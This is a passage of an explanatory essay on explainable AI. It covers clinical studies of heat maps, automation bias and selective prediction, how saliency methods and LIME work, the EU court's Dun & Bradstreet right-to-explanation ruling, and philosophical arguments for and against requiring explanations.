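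They also point out a circular problem with relying on trials alone. Dispatchers won't trust a black box until a trial shows that it helps, but the trial can't show this unless they trust it enough to act on its alerts. MASAI suggests that this problem can be overcome. Apart from the lead investigator, the radiologists didn't see the first results until the last woman had enrolled. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have come to trust the program during the trial, as further tests showed which of the women they called back had cancer. The increase in cancers found was 20% in the first report and 29% in the full trial, which fits this idea but could also be chance.

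### Why the results differed

The difference arose partly because the Swedish program could reduce work whether or not radiologists trusted it. A score of 9 or less sent the scan to one radiologist instead of two, and this rule accounted for almost all of the reduction in work. In Copenhagen, an alert had no effect unless a dispatcher acted on it.

That explains the reduced workload but not the extra cancers detected. A radiologist still had to decide to call each woman back, so if the program's output made the difference in those cases, it must have influenced the radiologist's decision.

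*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a discussion meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues report that two earlier studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian, found only 4–5% more cancers when AI was added to a single reader. They think MASAI's larger gain may be partly due to showing radiologists the scores and marks while they read. But the studies also used different software, so this is only a possibility.

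Neither the lack of reasons nor the false alarms can explain the difference alone, because neither system gave reasons and most of what each flagged was a false alarm. Only 1 in 14 of the Swedish scans with a score of 10 led to a cancer diagnosis, whereas more than 1 in 6 of the Copenhagen alerts were real. The missing reasons and false alarms may still have done more damage in Copenhagen, because a dispatcher has a frightened caller on the line and only seconds to decide, while a radiologist who doubts a mark can look again and call the woman back for more tests.

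This account is plausible, but neither trial tested it. The results support the conclusions that the Swedish procedure found more cancers with less work and that the Copenhagen alerts didn't make dispatchers noticeably faster. It is still unclear whether the dispatchers needed reasons, fewer false alarms, more training or more time. There is little other research. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a 2026 systematic review, found only three studies on recognizing cardiac arrests and activating the emergency response.

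A further trial could test whether reasons help by giving every dispatcher the alerts and, on a random half of the calls, highlighting the words that triggered them. In Copenhagen, dispatchers missed about 7% of cardiac arrests despite an alert. To have a good chance of detecting a fall to half that rate, researchers would need roughly 630 arrests in each group, which would take more than two and a half years at the pace of the original trial. They could find out much sooner whether highlighting speeds up recognition, because every recognized arrest provides a time to compare.

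Copenhagen could also try a design closer to Sweden's, in which an alert would send an ambulance automatically while the dispatcher kept talking. The ambulance would leave even if the dispatcher didn't trust the system. But the patient needs chest compressions before it arrives, so the dispatcher would still have to suspect a cardiac arrest and persuade the caller to start them.

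## Clinicians shown explanations from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues have already run a test like the one suggested for Copenhagen, which they published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They showed an AI model's results to all the hospital clinicians in the study, but explanations to only half. They deliberately made some bad models to find out whether explanations would protect clinicians from them.

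The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that the 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. An online survey gave each of them nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For every patient, they judged separately whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. Two cases came without AI, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. A randomly chosen 226 clinicians saw heat maps with the predictions, and the other 231 saw only the predictions.

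Some predictions came from a sound model and others from biased ones. One biased model gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows that model's heat map for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The map highlights signs of age, such as bone density, and areas outside the lungs. Jabbour said her team considered such maps obvious and expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model.

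AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the share of correct diagnoses in each condition:

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Sound model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy mainly by leading them to diagnose conditions that patients did not have. Heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points lost, and Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement (2.3 points before rounding) was not statistically significant. The maps may still have helped. A 95% confidence interval for such a difference extends about equally far on either side of the estimate, so if it includes zero, it also includes a recovery of about 4.6 points, or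 two-fifths of the loss. Even a recovery of that size would have left clinicians with most of the loss.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy while arguing that explanations can be counterproductive. The heat maps did not cause that fall, since accuracy fell further without them. Accuracy was 1.5 points higher with heat maps than without them when the model was sound, and about 2 points higher when it was biased, so this experiment gives no sign that the heat maps made clinicians more gullible.

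The clinicians also had little chance to learn what the models got wrong. Two-thirds of them didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and they saw only six cases with AI. The chest radiologists at Urbanside had learned about their tool's mistakes from daily use. Radiologists might also have understood the maps better than these clinicians, whose job was to treat patients.

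### How developers make a heat map

Suppose a frozen network gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia score *S*, and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*. The simplest kind of heat map takes three steps:

1. Run the X-ray through the network and record *S*.
2. Work out by calculus how quickly *S* would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This is ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ.
3. Colour each pixel according to the size of that number, ignoring whether it is positive or negative.

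Training uses almost the same calculation, but there the weights vary and the pixels stay fixed.

Maps made this way tend to be speckled, so many developers use a method called Grad-CAM, which produces smooth clouds of colour. The later layers of an image network contain many small grids of numbers. Each grid, *A*ₖ, records how strongly some pattern appears in each region of the X-ray. Grad-CAM gives every grid a weight, *α*ₖ, equal to the average of ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ over its cells. Then it adds up the weighted grids and discards negative totals:

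heat = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ)

Finally, it stretches the result to fit the X-ray.

When the program adds the grids together, the map loses the information a doctor would want. One grid might respond to the white haze of an infection, another to the edge of the heart and a third to a plastic tube, but a warm patch at the bottom of the lung looks the same whichever grid produced it. Separating the grids again wouldn't necessarily help, because most of them don't correspond to anything a doctor has a name for.

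The map from the age-biased model had the same limitation. It showed colour over the bones but couldn't show that the model was responding to the patient's age. A clinician had to notice that the colour was in the wrong place, infer that the model was responding to something other than pneumonia, and disregard a score she had already seen. She could also have assumed that the map was slightly inaccurate but the score was right. As Jabbour told the University of Michigan, the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The experiment doesn't show at which of these steps most people failed.

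A map can also leave out places that mattered. Suppose a network gives the highest possible score as soon as it detects one nodule, and an X-ray contains two. Making either nodule slightly fainter won't change the score, because the other is enough. The score's derivative is therefore zero at both nodules, and the simple map leaves them dark, even though the score would have been low without them.

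Some saliency maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues erased what trained networks had learned by replacing their weights with random numbers, and the maps from some methods hardly changed. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but this shows only that they depend on the network's weights, not that a doctor will interpret them correctly.

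### A second model that approximates the first

Two papers from 2021 argue that regulators and hospitals expect too much of such methods. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, who work on philosophy, law and statistics, published *Beware explanations from AI in health care* in the journal *Science*. Their main target is the kind of explanation that comes from a second, simpler model. LIME, the method that Amann and colleagues considered for the emergency calls, works roughly like this. It makes many altered copies, *z*, of the patient's data and records the black box's output for each one, *f*(*z*). It then looks for a simple formula, *g*, that makes this sum as small as possible:

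Σ *w*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

The weight *w*(*z*) is larger for copies that closely resemble the patient. The doctor sees *g*, perhaps as a list of the factors that counted most.

Nothing in that sum refers to whether the patient is ill. Babic and colleagues point out that developers fit the second model to the black box's predictions rather than the original data, so it can match a wrong prediction as closely as a right one. As Rudin argued, it also can't match the black box perfectly. Yet the doctor may feel that she now understands the prediction, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

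They add that explanations can be unstable. Changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation, and even an expert may be unable to say why. After a mistake, an approximate explanation could also lead investigators to the wrong cause, especially if the system has several black-box parts, each with its own approximate explanation.

These objections apply less directly to heat maps than to LIME. LIME fits a second model to the first, whereas the simple gradient map is a correct calculation about the network itself. The map misleads because it covers less than the doctor wants to know, so a better approximation wouldn't fix it. A better approximation might fix some of LIME's problems, and developers can at least measure how closely *g* matches *f* on copies they didn't use for fitting.

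The other paper, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021), considers how current techniques fail when doctors make decisions about individual patients. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation, both on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They also warn against requiring explainability for clinical use. This advice is conditional on the absence of suitable explanation methods, so someone could accept all of it and still want better methods.

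### Whether explanations raise confidence

An explanation that tells a doctor nothing wastes her time, and it does more harm if it also makes her trust a bad prediction. Babic and colleagues argue that this is likely, because people turn simple reasons into convincing stories, as doctors have often done with treatments that later proved useless.

Some experiments support the case against demanding explanations. In one from 2019, empty explanations produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. In another, by Mor Vered and colleagues (2023), explanations failed to reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), found conditions in which explanations reduced over-reliance.

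The evidence is clearer on how far people will follow a wrong suggestion. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

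Doctors are so strongly inclined to follow the machine's answer that an explanation has to persuade them to reject one they would otherwise accept, not just give them more information.

### The defence of approximate explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025, *Hastings Center Report*) argues that these explanations can be useful even though they are approximate. Scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false, and people rely on experts whose stated reasons may not describe their actual thinking. Hatherley and his co-authors claim three benefits, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

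One is functional understanding, the ability to predict how an output would change if the input changed. They cite a study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin (2021) in which explanations improved this ability. Wang and Yin tested members of the public on tasks such as predicting who would be arrested again, and explanations helped much less with a task that people knew little about. The study didn't test doctors, though it is reasonable to hope that they would benefit on medical tasks.

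The evidence is better for the second benefit, accuracy. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. All saw the same AI score, but a random group also saw a heat map. Those with the map performed 4.7 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). In a similar experiment at a Siemens factory, workers looking for faults in circuit boards performed 7.7 points better with heat maps (3.3 to 12.0). Because everyone had the AI score, these results isolate the effect of the explanation.

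But the medical result rests on only 50 X-rays, 7 of which contained a lesion. Judging by the reported figures, the AI missed two of those lesions and raised false alarms on three of the other 43 X-rays. Hatherley and colleagues quote Senoner's team as saying that experts with heat maps were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, but for radiologists that claim depends on these five mistakes. Senoner's team measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so finding one more of the seven lesions adds about 7 points. A gain of 4.7 points is equivalent to each radiologist finding two-thirds of one more lesion.

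The experiment still conflicts with a blanket claim that heat maps don't help. Its maps probably helped because they served a simpler purpose than Jabbour's. A radiologist looking for a small lesion benefits from knowing where the AI suspects one, because she can examine that spot herself, as the chest radiologists at Urbanside did. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians had to recognize from the map that the model was responding to age instead of disease, and looking harder at the bones would not have told them whether the patient had pneumonia.

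The third benefit is that explanations can help a clinician justify her decision. Hatherley and colleagues base this on *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022), which proposes "institutional explanations" of how a company designed the system, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with the people who would use it. A hospital should ask for this information, but it seems to justify the decision without the heat map. If a company reported that its model raised false alarms for most patients over 80, a doctor would have a good reason to ignore a high score for an 84-year-old, whatever the heat map showed.

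Hatherley and colleagues also suggest ways to limit doctors' over-reliance on AI. Software could make doctors record their own opinion or wait 30 seconds before seeing the AI's answer. It could also offer several possible answers, so the doctor has to choose. These measures might work equally well without explanations.

### What the newer studies found

Recent reviews don't support a general claim in either direction. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that explanations and statements of uncertainty had both good and bad effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias.

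In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last stages would have made explainable AI appear to add 6 points, though the prediction alone accounted for more than 5 of them. The neurosurgeons had also already seen each scan by the time they got the map, so even the last 0.8 points might not be due to it.

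In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of lung cancer, 20 physicians correctly judged whether a treatment would control the disease in 65% of cases when they had a model's predictions and an explanation of them, up from 57% when they had neither. The improvement may be real, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made people follow advice more often, including blind trust, would look beneficial.

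The kind of explanation and the person reading it also matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarizes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists who saw explanations of particular features in an image did better than those who saw comparisons with typical examples. They also became more receptive to the AI's advice, largely without realizing it, which would be a disadvantage when the advice was wrong. The paper also describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experts. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that, in research on skin disease led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both the benefits and the risks depended on the user's expertise.

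Less experienced clinicians may gain the most from explanations because they have the most to learn from a good model. They are also the most easily misled by a bad one, if the mammogram readers Dratsch studied are typical. An average over good and bad predictions could hide both effects.

### Hiding the wrong predictions

If clinicians can't spot bad predictions from explanations, a hospital might try to hide those predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians, using 45 real cases of respiratory failure. Each clinician judged three cases alone and then six with AI. For one randomly assigned group, the software hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. The other group saw every prediction.

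The researchers looked at treatment decisions on the questions the AI got wrong, along with a few correct predictions they deliberately hid to make the filter imperfect. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needless treatment | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
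| Missed treatment | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

Hiding the predictions brought needless treatment back to about its original level, but clinicians still left more patients without treatment they needed than they had without AI. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood a hidden prediction meant neither yes nor no. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as a no, or that the diagnoses left on the screen came to mind more easily. In respiratory failure, missed treatment may be more dangerous than needless treatment.

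The filter was also better than any that a hospital could buy, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide what to hide, whereas a real filter would have to guess which predictions were wrong. Clinicians who had used such tools before did regain their original accuracy, but they were also more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

Warning people about a model's errors is an easier alternative to explaining its outputs. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI on people classifying tissue samples. The disease, the samples and the AI were fictitious, so that participants couldn't draw on prior knowledge. Doctors with years of training, working under time pressure, might respond differently.

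### A failed explanation is not a needless one

In Jabbour's 2023 experiment, clinicians needed to know that the model was judging patients by their age, but neither those who received heat maps nor those who received no explanation found this out. The result is evidence against relying on heat maps to reveal such bias. It is sometimes used to argue more broadly that clinicians don't need explanations, but those who received none made more mistakes than those who received heat maps.

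A sentence like "this model gives a high score to almost everyone over 80" might have worked better. In an additive model like the one for pneumonia deaths, a doctor could have seen this in the age graph. Jabbour's team didn't test either kind of explanation, so nobody knows how many of the 11 lost points either would have recovered.

The maps might also be more useful to a developer than to a clinician. A clinician sees one map at a time and may dismiss a coloured collarbone as an oddity. A developer who looks at 500 maps and finds colour over the bones in most of them has much stronger evidence of a fault. Even Babic and colleagues accept that researchers can use approximate explanations to generate ideas to test. But another study by Adebayo's team (2022), cited by Hatherley and colleagues, suggests that these methods may miss a shortcut that nobody already suspects.

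Validation would probably have caught the age bias more easily. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital tests the model on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are 80 or over. Sixty of the older patients and 160 of the younger ones have pneumonia. If the model flags all the older patients and correctly clears 90% of the younger patients without pneumonia, its overall specificity is 576 out of 780, or 74%. That looks mediocre, but splitting the results by age shows a specificity of 90% for younger patients and zero for older ones. Hospitals already record every patient's age, so this check would take little extra work, and Jabbour herself recommends careful validation to find biased behaviour before anyone uses a model.

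That supports Ghassemi and colleagues' advice for this kind of fault. The advice would not have worked for the asthma rule, because the misleading pattern was also in the test data.

Some clinicians don't ask for explanations even when they disagree with a model. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team building a system to predict cerebral palsy in infants. A developer was surprised that the clinicians didn't demand detailed explanations. They compared their own judgement with a graph of the system's predictions for successive five-second windows. The graph didn't explain how the network worked, but it gave them more to compare with their observations than a single percentage would have. For one infant, the system predicted a 76% risk and the clinicians concluded that the risk was low, though their satisfaction with the graph isn't evidence that they were right.

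Babic and colleagues also accept that good performance isn't always enough. They would put accuracy first for a network that detects abnormal heart rhythms. But if a system predicted kidney damage in order to allocate scarce dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate, so that the rules are known before anyone applies them. In *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, a review of later work by Babic and Cohen, Price (2025) similarly distinguishes decisions where fair procedure is at stake from those where better performance may be worth some loss of understanding. A patient who is refused dialysis wants to know whether the hospital applied the same rule to him as to everyone else, and he can't learn that from an approximate explanation written after the decision.

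## A refused phone contract in Austria and a software rule in the United States

A company may owe someone an explanation even if explaining doesn't make its decisions more accurate. A rejected applicant might want to correct a mistake, change her plans or complain, and she can do little of this without knowing why the company turned her down. European courts have begun to decide what explanation she can demand. An American law on medical software also deals with explanation, but it covers what a doctor can check and gives the patient no right to an explanation.

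### Ten euros a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), describes the long dispute that followed.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people subject to automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic facts about her had counted equally. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not let her understand how the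 company had reached the score. The city of Vienna was supposed to enforce the ruling but decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, so CK went to court to have it enforced.

The second court noticed that the score CK had received showed very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court suspected that the company's information was untrue. Its expert said that CK needed to see the data about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. He also wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had treated her consistently.

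This list assumes that the assessment used a formula someone could write down, and nothing in the judgment suggests that a neural network produced the assessment. CK's problem was probably secrecy, as with COMPAS, and publishing the formula could have solved much of it.

### What the company has to explain

The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what EU law required. *Explanation and the right to explanation* notes that scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that it does, so CK can ask the company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The court reasoned that the GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, and that they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons for them.

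The court departed from the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation, because most people couldn't follow either. The company has to explain in plain language, and the complexity of its system doesn't excuse it from doing so. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the data about her had been different.

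Suppose, with invented figures, that a company adds up points for four facts and accepts anyone with at least 60. An applicant has 56:

| Fact about her | Points | What would have changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 24 | 12 | 18 points at age 30 |
| Female | 14 | 20 points for a man |
| Lives in district A | 10 | 16 points in district B |
| Two years at her address | 20 | 24 points after five years |

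Every row correctly states something that would have changed the result, but the rows are not equally useful to her. The last one helps her plan, and the one about sex gives her grounds to complain of discrimination. A company that mentioned only her age would be telling the truth but hiding what she most needed to know. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used and how, so leaving out the effect of sex would probably breach the duty.

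A company with a neural network could produce the same table by changing one entry at a time and rerunning the network. The court didn't say whether that would always be enough, and "principles actually applied" might require more. But this duty is milder than the one Hinton feared, since a company might meet it without knowing what any weight in its network stands for.

This requirement may be harder to meet with a second program that only approximates the first, because even a clear account of a different calculation doesn't explain the decision. The court said that if the score CK received differed from the one behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

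The Court of Justice also ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court handling the case, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that a country can't decide this in advance. CK may therefore never see the formula, but someone independent can check whether the explanation matches it, which matters because the company's account seems to have been wrong.

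### When a person signs the refusal

The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions made solely by automated means. A company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to certain high-risk systems, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organization that used the system for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

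The systems are those listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education and migration. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that AI used to judge people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. Most programs that read medical scans fall under separate rules for regulated products, so a patient generally couldn't use Article 86 to ask why a program had flagged her mammogram.

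It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The starting date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* is 2 August 2026. But in July 2026 the EU brought in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which postpones the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) describes the proposal for that law, which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so if the final law postpones only the same sections, Article 86 has applied since August. Even then, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to explain anything until December 2027. The GDPR right does not depend on any of these dates.

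### Planning around a rule and objecting to it

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral right to explanations, whether or not they have a legal one. She gives the example of Washington, D.C., which introduced a program in 2009 to rate its teachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The formula was complex and secret, and fired teachers could not find anyone to explain it.

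A teacher in that position can't argue for a better rule, change her teaching to meet the existing one, or show that someone has applied it wrongly to her. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things "informed self-advocacy". She thinks it matters most when institutions hold power over people who can't realistically avoid them. Her argument applies to human bureaucracies as well as algorithms.

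To establish a right, Vredenburgh has to show that explanations protect this ability better than anything else would. She uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that evidence of unfair treatment would be enough. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get a series of low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and without knowing why an employer cares about a score, they may not see anything to object to.

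The cost must also be tolerable. Vredenburgh accepts that a detailed personal explanation of every decision would cost too much. She asks instead for a simple account of the rules and the reasons for them, and for experts people can consult for free, like the caseworkers who help people claim benefits.

Her example from Australia shows how useful a simple account can be. The government used a program to find people who had been overpaid benefits, and it treated each person's income as if it were spread evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest, for a total of A$26,000. The program would calculate her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work and was entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people in her position could spot the error without an explanation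 of their own case.

That method was simple arithmetic. For a complex algorithm, Vredenburgh suggests that institutions could use a simpler model that approximates it. But the simpler model could be wrong about the people who most need an explanation. Suppose a lender's network refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, and a simple rule matches the network's decision for 95% of all applicants. The 50 mismatches could all be among the 100 refusals. Half the rejected applicants would then receive a rule under which they should have got the loan, much as CK received a score that should have got her the phone contract.

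Vredenburgh recognizes that false explanations can be useless or harmful. She would forbid a high-stakes procedure that distributes harms or things people are entitled to if people had no opportunity to understand how to comply. She allows more abstract explanations when an institution distributes benefits. She treats credit as an entitlement, and notes that American law already makes lenders give the "principal reasons" for every refusal. American employers, by contrast, have to justify their hiring methods when there is evidence of discrimination, such as a statistical pattern.

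Vredenburgh also disagrees with the Court of Justice about what would help someone plan. The court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. Vredenburgh wants people to know the relevant rules and what generally causes the outcome the institution cares about, such as repaying a loan. She thinks this would discourage people from gaming the score. But a borrower who pays off her debts may become a safer customer and still be refused because of her postcode. The borrower needs to know what the lender wants and what its program measures, and to be able to object if they differ.

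### If we already know the good reasons

Scott Robbins, a philosopher then at Delft University of Technology, thinks it is a mistake to require AI to be explainable. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), he writes that he expects his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but not if she suddenly starts dancing. He concludes that the need for an explanation depends on the action, not on who performs it. For instance, a bank's program can flag a suspicious card payment without giving reasons, because the customer can confirm that she made it.

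This is a weak objection to Vredenburgh. Robbins thinks CK deserves an explanation because the company refused her a contract, whether a clerk or a program made the decision.

Harmless decisions are harder to identify than Robbins suggests. He thinks a program for detecting malignant moles needs no explanation because a "malignant" result only leads to a biopsy. But a "benign" result can leave a cancer in place. He also says that a program that listens for cardiac arrests can't do harm, since at worst it misses one that the dispatcher would have missed anyway. He acknowledges in a footnote that dispatchers might come to rely on its silence. False alarms can also send ambulances where nobody needs them.

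His more ambitious argument is what he calls a catch-22:

1. If a decision needs an explanation, a person must be able to check whether the reasons for it are acceptable.
2. She can do that only if she already knows which reasons are acceptable.
3. If she knows them, a programmer can write them into an ordinary program.
4. So there is no need for machine learning.

The third step doesn't follow, because someone can know that a reason is acceptable without knowing how much it should count. A lender may be sure that income, debts and missed payments are all relevant and still not know whether to lend to someone with a high income and two missed payments. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 kinds of applicant, and agreeing that all ten facts are relevant doesn't settle which kinds to refuse. Records of past loans could help the lender decide.

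Machine learning can estimate the weights from those records and present them in a form people can read. The additive model for pneumonia did this with age. Doctors already knew that older patients were in more danger, but the data showed how the risk rose with age. Staff could inspect a lending model of the same kind, remove a factor they found unacceptable, and tell each applicant how many points she had lost and why.

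The second step is too strong as well. A loan officer can recognize that race is an unacceptable reason without a complete list of acceptable ones. She will also meet reasons she can't judge at first. Robbins imagines a diagnostic program that relies on a particular eye colour. He says researchers could test whether eye colour indicates the disease and, if so, write it into an ordinary program. But machine learning would still have been needed to find the connection.

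His argument works better against black boxes. If a neural network used only the lender's ten accepted facts, an applicant could learn which facts it had used but not how it had combined them. Several accepted facts, such as job and address, could together stand in for ethnicity. This is a good reason to use a readable model for loans, as Rudin would, but it doesn't make machine learning redundant.

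### Giving the machine a different job

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, agrees with Robbins that the decision is what people need to be able to explain. He suggests using opaque AI in ways that still let people give their own reasons for a decision. In one of his examples, a program suggests which tests a doctor should run to investigate possible sepsis. The doctor can then explain her diagnosis by citing the test results, without mentioning the program.

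In another example, a health insurer's program automatically pays claims that score highly enough. It sends the rest to employees, who judge them without AI. An employee who rejects a claim can explain why to the customer, and customers whose claims are paid have no need to complain. The phone company could have used credit scores in the same way, to approve customers but never to refuse them.

This would protect people like CK from an unexplained refusal, but it wouldn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose employees reject 20% of the claims they check, and the program sends them 30% of claims from one district and 60% from another. They will reject 6% of all claims from the first district and 12% from the second, even if they apply the same standards to everyone. Each rejected customer will get a true and relevant reason, but only a comparison of the two districts would reveal that the insurer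 automatically paid some claims with the same fault because they came from the other district.

### Whether medicine is different

Some philosophers argue that opaque medical AI is politically illegitimate. Jocelyn Maclure bases this argument on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires those who exercise public power to justify it with reasons that citizens with different values could all accept. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that the argument could mean either of two things.

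It could mean that institutions must base decisions on knowledge of how the AI works. Da Silva thinks this version faces the same difficulties as other calls for explainable AI, including that there is no agreed standard for how much a doctor has to understand. Or it could mean that the state must justify allowing the AI to be used in medicine. A regulator can do that by showing that it has rigorously tested the system's accuracy and safety, without describing how the system works inside. Da Silva concludes that public reason allows at least lower-risk opaque systems, though he accepts that explanations may sometimes help with testing.

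The reply is convincing about whether a product may be sold, since regulators approve medicines on similar grounds. But it depends on the regulator having good evidence, and few AI devices authorized in the United States have been through trials that measured benefits to patients. It also leaves out the patient who asks why someone else received a scarce treatment and he didn't, since a regulator's approval of the program doesn't explain that decision.

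*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. Jurors chose between AI systems that differed in how accurate and how explainable they were. They favoured accuracy in the two medical scenarios, diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy in hiring and criminal justice.

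Jurors who favoured explanation said it helps people improve their prospects and makes bias easier to find and correct. The first reason is close to Vredenburgh's. A rejected job applicant can get more training before she applies again, but a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly. The kidney result is more surprising, because choosing who gets a scarce organ seems to raise the same question of fairness as rationing dialysis. Perhaps jurors thought wasting a kidney on a poor match was worse than leaving a patient without an explanation.

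Thirty-six people can't represent the whole country, and the more accurate systems they considered were also harder to explain. Rudin would ask whether that trade-off was real before putting it to a vote. A majority's preference also doesn't settle what an institution owes the person it turns down. But the juries' results are still evidence against assuming that patients want explanations as much as job applicants do.

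### Software that a doctor can check

American law lets some medical software avoid regulation if a doctor can check its reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a medical device, and so needs no authorization from the FDA, if it meets four conditions:

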